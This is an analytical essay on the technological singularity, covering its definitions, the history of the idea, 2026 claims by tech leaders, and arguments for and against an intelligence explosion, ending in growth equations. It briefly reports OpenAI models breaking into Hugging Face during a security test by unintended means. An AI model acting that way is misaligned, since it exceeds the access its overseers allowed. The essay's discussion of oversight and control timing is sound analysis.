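# The technological singularity, hidden weaknesses in powerful AI, and controls before the peak

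## What people mean by a technological singularity

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technical progress, driven by machine intelligence, becomes too fast for people to predict or direct. Its proponents usually expect it to happen through an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, which then design even better ones. The idea dates from the 1950s and 1960s, and for most of its history it was discussed mainly by mathematicians, futurists and science-fiction writers. Some people now add a second claim, that a powerful AI system's hidden weaknesses become apparent only near the peak of its capability, when they can do the most damage. Anyone who accepts both claims has a reason to want inspection and control in place early. The strength of that reason depends heavily on what "singularity" means, and people who use the word in 2026 disagree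 about its meaning.

On July 25, 2026, the podcast *Relentless* published an interview with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. "We are now, like, in the singularity," Altman said, and he predicted that it would be "awesome for the world". Two days later ABC News, in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), explained the word as the threshold at which AI can improve itself. Fortune (2026), reporting on the same interview that day, explained it as AI that surpasses humans. These thresholds are different, because a model might write much of the code for its successor and still be worse than most people at running a shop, or be better than people at nearly everything and still be unable to produce a better model. Altman's own meaning is unclear, since that month he also described the change as one continuous exponential with no single tipping point, which fits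 neither explanation very well.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney replied on July 31 that Altman was wrong. Their reply, *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), takes two tests from the definition that Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction author, gave in 1993. The machine must repeatedly improve itself, and its intelligence must exceed that of humans. They argue that present models fail both. A large language model, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, stops learning when its training ends. Its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, stay fixed while people use it. The OpenAI models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test that July were unchanged afterwards. On the second test, they say that comparing machine and human intelligence makes no sense, because there is "no single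 ladder" that people and machines both climb.

The point about fixed weights is correct, but Vinge's definition never required a machine that rewrites itself as it runs. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, expected progress to involve "the creation of still more intelligent entities", and a model with frozen weights can help create its successor by writing training code or generating data for it. Riemer and Peter know this, and they reply that people still start and run every such loop. This is the stronger half of their argument, but it depends on how much of the work people still do, which can change from one year to the next. The ladder objection is weaker than it seems, because a machine can be better than people at every task on a list without anyone combining the tasks into one score. Altman and his two critics may hardly disagree on the facts, since he seems to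 be talking about the speed of improvement while they are talking about what does the improving.

*Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects several similar announcements made by others in the technology business in 2026. Elon Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity". Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, told their investors in August that it had begun on January 1, though they admitted that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Their evidence was that Stripe's new sign-ups had jumped 50% in a year and that the median new customer was earning 50% more than its 2025 counterpart had at the same stage. Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, placed humanity "in the foothills". Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in October that the singularity was here,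 but he meant that AI speeds up the whole of science until people struggle to keep pace (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*). His examples came from mathematics, biology and laboratory robotics.

Then, on a December 6 podcast, Altman said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". Sanders (2026) notes in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that the term has no agreed measurable threshold. Without one, a person can say in July that the singularity has begun and then say in December that it is about to begin.

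### Where the idea came from

The word "singularity" entered the subject through an obituary of John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how technology and ways of life were changing ever faster, as if heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could not go on living as they had. Von Neumann's part in the story amounts to that one sentence, which is Ulam's summary rather than a direct quotation and doesn't mention intelligent machines. Just before it, Ulam quotes von Neumann's worry that "the present curiosities in science may cease", so the two friends may have had the fate of science in mind as much as its speed.

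"Essential singularity" is also a technical term in mathematics, as both men knew. At a simpler singularity, such as that of 1/x at zero, a function goes to infinity. At an essential singularity, it approaches no limit, finite or infinite. For example, e^(1/z) comes arbitrarily close to every complex value in any neighbourhood of zero, however small. Ulam did not explain whether he meant the phrase technically. If he did, it suggests a future that closer study cannot determine. Popular accounts tend to use the image of a rising curve instead. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), for example, traces the name to a function that breaks down, usually because it has gone toward infinity.

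The idea of an ultraintelligent machine came from I. J. Good, a British statistician. In a passage that Vinge later quoted, Good defined it as one that would greatly outdo even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good had already used the word "explosion" for this in a 1959 lecture at IBM. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that later retellings sometimes drop. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, but admitted he could not foresee how, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He also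 thought, wrongly, that someone would more probably than not build the first one within the twentieth century.

Vinge combined these ideas in an essay for a symposium that NASA sponsored in March 1993. He began with accelerating technology, named the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence as the cause of the coming change, and described the result as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". That intelligence might come from AI, but also from large computer networks that "wake up", people joined so closely to computers that the pair counted as superhuman, or biological improvements to the brain. He thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely easier than building an artificial one. He also thought that von Neumann had still been thinking of normal progress, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he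 expected a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, popularized the idea in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near* and dated the singularity to 2045. AI Impacts reconstructed his calculation in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. He estimated that all human brains together perform about 10²⁶ computations per second. He expected that in the early 2030s $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ computations per second and the world would spend $1 trillion a year on computing. That is a billion times $1,000, so one year's purchases would provide 10²⁶ computations per second, equal to all human brains together. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy the same amount. The date therefore depends on the price of computing, and the calculation doesn't involve machines designing other machines.

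In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps his earlier date but defines the event as a merger in which people will extend their brains with artificial neurons in the cloud and multiply their computing power by millions. He warns against reading "singularity" literally, because exponential growth does not imply infinity. He uses the word as a metaphor for a change that people cannot comprehend at their present level of intelligence. He expects that inability to be temporary, since "we will enhance our cognition quickly enough to adapt". Kurzweil therefore expects humans to be part of the change, whereas Vinge feared they would be left outside it, unable to follow what was happening.

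### Three meanings

These writers describe three different ideas: accelerating progress, an intelligence explosion, and a point past which prediction fails. Any one of these could be true even if the other two were false. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2007 that the definitions conflict, and the history supports his argument.

The first sense is acceleration. Kurzweil reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he was writing *The Singularity is Nearer* as when *The Singularity Is Near* came out in 2005, a doubling roughly every sixteen or seventeen months. People designed those computers, using tools that improved and helped with the next design. This was a kind of feedback, but it did not resemble Good's machine. The future also remained predictable in this respect, since the trend was so regular that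 Kurzweil felt able to extend it forty years ahead.

An intelligence explosion could happen while the rest of the world kept changing at its usual pace. If a company's AI systems designed their own successors, with each generation arriving faster than the last, clinical trials and power station construction would still take years. People might also still be able to predict the results of an explosion, at least on the questions they care about most. Someone playing chess against a much stronger program cannot predict its moves but can be almost certain that it will win.

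Predictions often fail even when machines are not involved. Ulam remembered von Neumann's forecasts of the Second World War as amazingly correct, but after the war von Neumann wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely almost at once. How far ahead someone can predict depends on the forecaster and the question. Sanders reports that Altman, in his December interview, could not say whether the work that future models do quickly would otherwise have taken a hundred years or a thousand. Altman could not predict the size of the change, though he does not doubt its direction.

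Some definitions combine several conditions. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* requires a radical break in human history, AIs comprehensively more intelligent than people as the trigger, a duration of at most about a decade, and outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee. All four together can be no more probable than the least probable one, but evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for all of them. Stripe's sales figures, for example, are fair evidence that one part of the economy is accelerating, but they have no bearing on whether machines are designing better machines. The distinction matters to anyone deciding when to inspect AI systems. Acceleration alone shortens the time available. An intelligence explosion would also take the design work away from humans, and if outcomes were unpredictable, inspectors would be unsure what to look for.

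### Human-level AI and superintelligence

People often use "human-level AI" and "superintelligence" in place of "singularity". Human-level AI can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as people can, and superintelligence is far better than the best people at nearly all of it. Both terms describe what a system can do at a given time, whereas a singularity is a process that unfolds over time, involving how fast things change and whether people can keep up.

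Human-level AI, superintelligence and the singularity can happen separately. Human-level AI might arrive and then improve slowly because the next steps are hard. Superintelligence might take a century of small gains to build, with people adjusting all the while. According to the publisher's summary of Kurzweil's 2024 book, AI will pass human levels by the end of this decade and become superintelligent during the 2030s, and the singularity will follow by 2045. Vinge, by contrast, had little doubt that people who could build a machine as intelligent as themselves would build a more intelligent one shortly afterwards.

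Vinge also distinguished two meanings of "more intelligent". A humanlike mind that runs a million times faster has what he called weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity would be a difference in kind. To illustrate it, he asked whether a thousand years of dog thoughts, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. Weak superhumanity might be enough for a singularity in the sense of acceleration, because many fast workers of ordinary ability can do a great deal of research. Prediction is more likely to fail with strong superhumanity.

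### How companies train, test and release a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Its developers start with pre-training, in which they train a neural network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, adjusting the network's weights a little after each error. They then train it further on tasks where people or automatic checks score its answers, so that it follows instructions and solves problems. Near the end of training, and sometimes earlier, staff test what the model can do, including dangerous tasks such as breaking into computers. They often run these tests in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the outside world.

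Before releasing a finished model to the public, a company can use it internally, for instance to write code for the next model. This internal deployment may last for months or be the model's only use. ABC News reports that in April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release a model called Mythos because people could use it to get past cybersecurity protections across the internet. By June, the company had made an equally powerful model available to some customers. That same month, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to share their models with the federal government for evaluation before a wider release.

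Misalignment means that a model pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. It differs from incompetence, where the model tries to do the right thing and fails, and from misuse, where the model does what a malicious person asks. Riemer and Peter would object to the word "aims", since in their view models have no goals of their own and only act on goals that people give them. Their objection does not apply to unintended means. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, they were pursuing a goal their testers had set, but by means nobody had intended.

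### Which peak

The claim about hidden weaknesses places them near a "peak", but a singularity in the mathematical sense has no peak. Take a quantity that grows like 1/(T − t), where t is the present time and T is a fixed future date. With time in years, the quantity is 1 a year before T, 10 a tenth of a year before, and 100 a hundredth of a year before. Neither the quantity nor its rate of growth has a highest value. Only a process that meets a limit has a peak, and it then has more than one, because its size and its rate of growth each have a highest value.

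The peak rate is reached when capability is growing fastest, before limits slow it. Peak capability is the highest level that a system, or a line of systems, reaches. On the simplest S-shaped curve, the logistic, growth is fastest at half the final level, so capability still has to double after progress starts to slow. A slowdown therefore doesn't mean that the danger has passed. Peak capability can be identified only afterwards, because any plateau may end when the next model comes out.

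The other meaning of "peak" is the last point at which people can still stop or redirect what is happening. Altman came close to this sense in December, when he doubted that people could "push the button on full RSI" (recursive self-improvement, AI systems doing the work that produces more capable ones) and be confident that nothing would go wrong. He wants limits on how fast and how far RSI may go. Vinge wrote that even the largest avalanche starts with something small, and that people still have the freedom to set the initial conditions, though they may not know which nudge is the right one.

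The last point of intervention could come well before the peak rate, and years before peak capability. Its timing also depends on who is intervening. A company can halt a model during training or internal deployment, but a regulator who first sees the model on the day of release may be too late if the model has already helped to build its successor. Since nobody can predict when the peak rate or peak capability will occur, "controls before the peak" makes sense as a plan only if it means controls before the last point of intervention, although that date is also uncertain.

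## The argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

How soon people lose the chance to intervene depends a great deal on whether machines really would design better machines, as Good supposed in 1965. His argument takes up only three sentences. Broken into steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
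3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on, and the result is an intelligence explosion.

Step 1 is a definition, so it can't be false, but it gives no reason to think anyone will build such a machine. Step 3 follows from the two before it. Step 4 also requires that the process can repeat, an assumption that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, notes Good left implicit. For the process to repeat, the machine must design something better than itself, which is a stronger requirement than designing something better than people could design.

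In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplies the missing step. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it is within the range of what people can design. The machine is a better designer than people, so it can go beyond that range and design a machine better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor. But this reasoning does not establish how large each improvement would be, and a series of ever smaller improvements might not raise intelligence very far.

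### Chalmers's version

Chalmers sorts artificial intelligence into three levels. What he calls AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++, or superintelligence, is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument is then:

1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
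3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after", within decades. These figures are deliberately cautious. In 2010 he thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but he would have been surprised to see it within thirty years.

Every line of the argument also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention, and later adds shortages of resources such as energy and money. He doesn't count everything that prevents a singularity as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion almost trivially true. A nuclear war that destroyed the world's chip factories would be a defeater.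 If each improvement in AI turned out smaller than the last, the third premise would be false, because shrinking improvements don't count as a defeater.

### Getting to human level and past it

Chalmers has two main reasons to expect human-level AI. First, the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster.

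Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no computer could reproduce human thought, while John Searle and Ned Block argued that a perfect imitation of a person's behaviour might still lack a mind. Chalmers replies to Dreyfus and Penrose that an intelligent machine need not be an ordinary computer. If the brain depends on unusual quantum processes, as Penrose believes, engineers could try to build machines that use them too. Chalmers sets aside Searle and Block's objection by measuring intelligence only by what a system does, since a machine that produced superintelligent designs would change the world whether or not it understood them.

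AI companies have taken a different route, machine learning. Two prominent critics of the explosion don't dispute this premise. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh predicted that AI would surpass the human level within 30 or 40 years. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. Both doubt that an intelligence explosion would follow.

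To get from AI to AI+, Chalmers relies on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation isn't obviously extendible either, since a more accurate simulation of an ordinary brain is still an ordinary brain. Machine learning looks much more promising, because people can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

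Walsh replies that progress in learning algorithms has been neither especially fast nor easy, and that a system that learns to perform a task doesn't also learn to improve how it learns. For example, by 2016 deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, had greatly improved speech recognition, but the resulting systems had not improved deep learning itself. This stage of Chalmers's argument doesn't require them to, because people are still making the improvements. Walsh himself attributes the recent gains largely to bigger data sets and deeper networks, which is the kind of extension Chalmers had in mind.

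Walsh's objection is stronger against the next step, in which machines must take over the work, though his evidence is dated. Recognizing speech doesn't help a machine design a neural network, but writing code does. Walsh also notes that people improve at a particular task much more easily than they improve at learning. But engineers can copy a model and edit it directly, which people can't do with their own brains.

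Walsh also objects that human intelligence is treated as a tipping point for no good reason. He asks whether a machine would have to surpass the average person or the cleverest one who ever lived. Chalmers can accept this objection, because he allows that the process could begin below human level with any system able to design a better one. But Walsh is right that people might build a machine more intelligent than themselves that still couldn't set off an explosion.

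### The proportionality thesis

The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is true and people can build a system δ times as intelligent as themselves, where δ is greater than 1, that system can build one at least δ times as intelligent as itself. After n rounds, the latest system is at least δⁿ times as intelligent as people. Reaching a hundred times the human level takes 49 rounds if intelligence grows by 10% a round (δ = 1.1), and seven if it doubles each round.

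An intelligence explosion may not happen if each gain is smaller than the last. Chalmers considers a case in which a 10% increase leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every generation is better than the last, as Good expected, but an infinite number of them would finish only about 21% above the starting point. The thesis could also fail because intelligence has a nearby upper limit, or because more intelligent systems aren't much better at design. Chalmers thought the thesis was the most promising target for an opponent. In a later reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, he expressed "a mild disappointment" that none of them had focused on it.

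His own evidence for the thesis is thin. He suggests that a 10% gain in the relevant abilities would probably lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10%, and he gives Alan Turing as an example. He says Turing was better at design than an average person by a relatively small amount, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing important.

Thorstad objects that this example comes from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries still remained, so it is little evidence about whether returns would stay high over many rounds. He adds that it conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much less able to design a computer. The gap in design ability may not have been small. Turing's machines also had no obvious ability to design anything. Thorstad is right about all of this,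 but the thesis could still be true without this example.

Chalmers also argues, as a fallback, that a small rise in intelligence combined with a large rise in speed could still have some of the effects of an explosion. Walsh replies, adapting Vinge's dog example, that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. But AI+ is by definition more intelligent than any human, and a first-rate researcher who could do a year's thinking in a week would get a great deal done, even though some experiments would still take a month to run.

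### Harder ideas and copied researchers

Thorstad expects returns to fall mainly because good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The easiest fish are caught first, and the ones left are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs that American regulators approved, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

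The best-known measurement concerns computer chips, whose density has doubled roughly every two years for decades. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) report that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They find research productivity falling everywhere they look.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on an earlier version of their work, objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings a chip is more than thirty million times as dense as at the start, and the next doubling has to add as much density as the chip already has, so it isn't surprising that it takes more people. If we count transistors instead of doublings, a researcher today achieves over a million times as much as one did in 1970. This is a fair point about the word, but the proportionality thesis is about proportionate gains, so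 doublings are the right thing to count and the objection doesn't rescue the thesis.

The finding's implications for AI depend on whether the researchers are humans or software. An eighteenfold rise over about four decades means that each doubling took roughly 15% more researchers than the one before. A fixed number of researchers would therefore take longer over each doubling, and a human workforce can't grow by 15% every two years forever. A software workforce can grow much faster. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a common way of measuring AI labour, which multiplies the available computing power by how efficiently the AI uses it. By this measure, when efficiency doubles, the same computers can do the work of twice as many researchers. If the next doubling needs only 15% more work, the larger workforce will finish it in less than 60% of the time the last one took, and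 the doubling after that will be faster still.

The 15% in this calculation comes from chips, and AI software might get harder to improve much more quickly. The calculation also assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work, but researchers duplicate one another's efforts and spend time coordinating. Copies of one model are probably more likely than different people to have the same idea. Thorstad adds that fishing-out is a property of the problems themselves, so it won't go away when machines do the research. He is right, but a workforce can still solve harder problems if it grows faster than the difficulty does. Bloom and colleagues' figure is good evidence against an explosion driven by a fixed number of researchers, but it doesn't rule out one in which the researchers' own discoveries increase their number.

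This kind of explosion can happen without any single system becoming much more intelligent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls it a labour explosion and treats it as something like a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent whenever that was more productive.

### Bottlenecks and limits

Copying researchers speeds up only some parts of the work. Thorstad borrows an argument from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues to show how much the other parts limit overall progress. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth takes as long as ever, the whole process is only ten times faster. In AI development the slow part might be building chip factories, finding computing power for experiments or collecting training data.

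People disagree about how serious these obstacles are. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues that a lack of data could hold AI back. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a data shortage would slow an explosion but probably not stop progress from accelerating. Even a tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of progress into one. Thorstad's arithmetic is therefore strong evidence against endless growth, but it doesn't rule out a burst of progress fast enough to leave inspectors far behind.

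It is also unclear how far away the physical limits are. Thorstad points out that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom and that a new chip plant costs billions of dollars. Chalmers agrees that physics must stop the process somewhere, but would find it surprising if evolution had brought human intelligence close to the limit. Walsh sees just as little reason to assume that the limit is far above us.

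Walsh also appeals to the theory of computation. Some problems are undecidable, meaning that no general procedure can solve every case, and others become harder so quickly that even exponential growth in computing power can't keep up. But people face the same limits and have still designed AI systems. Walsh acknowledges that much of AI relies on rules of thumb that work well enough in practice.

Forecasts of runaway growth have a poor record. Thorstad cites a 1960 model that extrapolated the world population's accelerating growth to an infinite number of people by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would instead level off at around 11 billion by 2100. He concludes that the singularity hypothesis is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, because it requires fast growth to continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

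How extraordinary exponential growth would be depends on its speed. It can be slow, as in a savings account that pays 1% interest, an example from a post on the blog of Princeton University's CITP. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, while intelligence doubling every two years would take 20. He presents the 20-year figure as too slow for an explosion, but it easily meets Chalmers's standard of "within decades". Thorstad's objections therefore do more to weaken the view that superintelligence will arrive within days or months of human-level AI than to weaken Chalmers's argument.

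### Whether intelligence has a scale

Talk of a thousandfold increase in intelligence assumes that intelligence is a quantity. Walsh points out that exponential growth on one scale is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so whether there is an explosion depends partly on how we measure. Chalmers admits this and asks only for a scale that fits our intuitions reasonably well. Even that may be hard to find, since Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, argues that ordinary measures such as IQ lose their meaning for minds far beyond our own. Someone who heard Chalmers speak on the subject complained on the website of the IEET, a technology think tank, that he refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. His paper does define them, but its definition of AI++ relies on the gap in intelligence between a person and a mouse, which nobody knows how to measure.

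Thorstad uses the problem of scale to argue against an intelligence explosion. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, yet few would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a survey in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

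Chess and Go are weaker examples than they look. Both use Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. A 400-point lead means an expected score about ten times the opponent's, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. The same results can count as slow progress by rating or explosive progress by odds, and neither measures how much better the program has become at designing AI.

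Chalmers's solution is to avoid the word "intelligence". He takes some ability G, perhaps programming, that helps a system build other systems with proportionately more of G. He then takes an ability we care about, H, such as scientific reasoning, and supposes that a large enough increase in G always brings at least a small increase in H. If people can build a system with more G than they have, G will explode and H will increase with it.

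This version no longer needs a single scale, but it needs the two abilities to be linked. Machines might, for example, become far better at programming without getting much better at making peace. Chalmers thinks the link is likely to hold for enough abilities to be interesting, partly because a system that is very good at design could build another system with an ability it lacks. His reformulation seems to answer the objection about scale, but it keeps the proportionality thesis under another name.

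### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, thinks the idea of a mind improving by itself is mistaken, because intelligence works only as part of a larger system. He doubts that a human brain placed in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, and he notes that children who grow up without human culture don't develop human intelligence. He also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems. If so, he says, there is no such thing as general intelligence.

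Yudkowsky answered him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The theorem averages over every possible problem, including those in worlds unlike ours, where the past is no guide to the future. In Yudkowsky's example of a biased coin, a rule that assumes a 73% chance of heads does perfectly if that is the true bias and badly otherwise. A rule that estimates the bias from earlier flips does nearly as well after a couple of hundred flips and also works for other coins. The second rule is more general in any world that contains patterns. Humans are more general in the same way because, unlike octopuses, they can walk on the Moon, where they did not evolve.

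Yudkowsky clearly has the stronger argument about the theorem, but the importance of surroundings is harder to dismiss. His best example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and was far better than any human after three days. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games cheaply. An AI researcher has to run expensive experiments and then work out what the results mean.

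Chollet also points to science, which improves itself because discoveries help people make further discoveries. In the interview *François Chollet*, from AI Podcast Clips, he argues that science isn't exploding because when one part speeds up, another becomes the bottleneck. He treats the rising number of published papers as a measure of the resources science consumes. Bloom and colleagues found something similar. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a discovery that makes AI cheaper to run creates more AI researchers, whereas a discovery in physics doesn't create more physicists.

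In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish intelligence, which belongs to an individual mind, from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems with the help of things such as tools. Human intelligence has not changed much, they say, though people can do far more than they once could. An AI would inherit many of our tools and all of our libraries, so it wouldn't have to start from nothing, but it would still have to wait for new factories and laboratories.

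More recently, Chollet has compared improving intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller. He regards intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound, so past a certain point any improvement is marginal. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, agrees that intelligence isn't like height but thinks the rest of Chollet's claim is mostly wrong. Even if Chollet is right, there is no reason to think human brains are already near that bound, and the bound would not restrict how many AI systems could run at once or how fast.

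### The "self" in self-improvement

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. The question matters because no single machine currently improves itself from one round to the next. A company decides to build a new model, pays for the computing power, uses its current model for some of the work, and then decides whether the result is worth keeping.

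Salvaggio is mostly concerned with judgement, and cites a technical paper's point that anyone who builds such a loop assumes an automatic signal can replace a human judge. Sometimes it can, as when a computer checks whether code works or a mathematical answer is correct, and training on such checks has made models much better at coding and mathematics. It is harder to check automatically whether a research question is worth asking.

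Salvaggio cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which researchers gave AI models the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The scientists who wrote the papers graded the results. The models could build the software for their experiments, but they didn't take feedback and kept going when an approach was obviously failing. Salvaggio compares an unattended system of this kind to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker.

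The experiment is good evidence about the models tested, though the weakness may not last. In November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was "a couple of months away".

Definitions of self-improvement differ in how much of the work people can still do. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* includes cases in which humans do almost all of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves "full" recursive self-improvement for systems that can build their successors entirely by themselves. Good's argument doesn't strictly require the full version. If each model makes the next one easier to build and earns the money to pay for it, self-improvement can accelerate while people are still involved, at least until they become the slowest part of the process.

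The people who start and pay for each round can also refuse to. Chalmers would call their refusal a motivational defeater, and he considers defeaters of this kind the most likely reason for a singularity not to happen. He isn't confident that they would work for long. When he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, the consensus was that the United States would not prevent the creation of such systems, because a foreign power might then build them first. The role of people and companies is therefore stronger evidence that an explosion could be stopped than that anyone would stop it.

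### Which premise carries the most weight

The argument depends most on the proportionality thesis. Walsh and Thorstad can accept human-level AI and still reject an intelligence explosion, because they expect each gain in ability to produce less progress than the one before. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly predicts that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential.

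The thesis doesn't have to hold forever or for every kind of system. With gains of 10% a round, 49 rounds would produce a hundredfold increase. Chalmers supports the thesis with one example from the beginning of computing, and Thorstad's case against it comes mainly from industries in which all the researchers were human. Thorstad is right that so little evidence can't justify confidence in an explosion, but it can't rule one out either.

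## When self-improvement runs away and when it levels off

Chalmers counts rounds of improvement but doesn't say how long they take, so the same series could last a year or several centuries. To find out whether the process speeds up or levels off, researchers use an equation in which the speed of progress depends on the capability reached so far.

The simplest model of self-improvement is dI/dt = c × I^p. Here I is capability, dI/dt is its increase per year, and c is a constant that sets the initial speed. The exponent p determines how much a more capable system speeds up further progress. Each doubling of capability multiplies the yearly increase by 2^p.

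### Three kinds of growth

If p is 1, capability grows by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth. If p is below 1, the percentage falls as capability rises, so growth is slower than exponential. If p is above 1, the percentage rises, and each doubling takes less time than the last. The doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many fit into a finite period, so capability becomes infinite on a definite date.

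If p = 1.5, c = 0.5 a year and I = 1 at the start, the solution is I = 16/(4 − t)², where t is the time in years. The table compares this curve with two others that start at the same level and speed.

| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 3.5 | 3.52 | 5.75 | 64 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

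After one year the three curves are still close together, and with noisy data nobody could tell them apart. After three years, the p = 1.5 curve is more than three times as high as the exponential. Its first three doublings take about 14, 10 and 7 months, while every doubling of the exponential takes nearly 17.

The date of the blow-up depends heavily on p. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) gives a general formula for the time until it happens, which reduces to 1/(c(p − 1)) years when I starts at 1. With c = 0.5, that is 2 years for p = 2 and 20 years for p = 1.1. Kendiukhov also points out that any exponent can match the present growth rate with a suitable c. A forecaster therefore cannot infer p from the current speed of AI progress and has to know how that speed changes as capability rises.

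A rising growth rate doesn't prove that a blow-up is coming. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continued, the measure would outgrow every exponential but remain finite on every date. Toby Ord, who wrote the paper, doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. Those who use the equation think it may describe part of the rise well, and that something it leaves out will take over before the final date.

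### What the exponent depends on

For AI, p depends mainly on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling all the research ever done on the software makes it four times as efficient.

Suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed number of computers. As the software's efficiency, S, increases, the same computers can run more AI researchers, so the amount of research done each year rises in proportion to S. But the stock of past research also grows, in proportion to S^(1/r), so a given amount of new research adds a smaller fraction to it. The percentage growth of S is therefore proportional to S divided by S^(1/r), or S^(1 − 1/r). Multiplying by S gives the yearly increase, which is proportional to S^(2 − 1/r), so p = 2 − 1/r.

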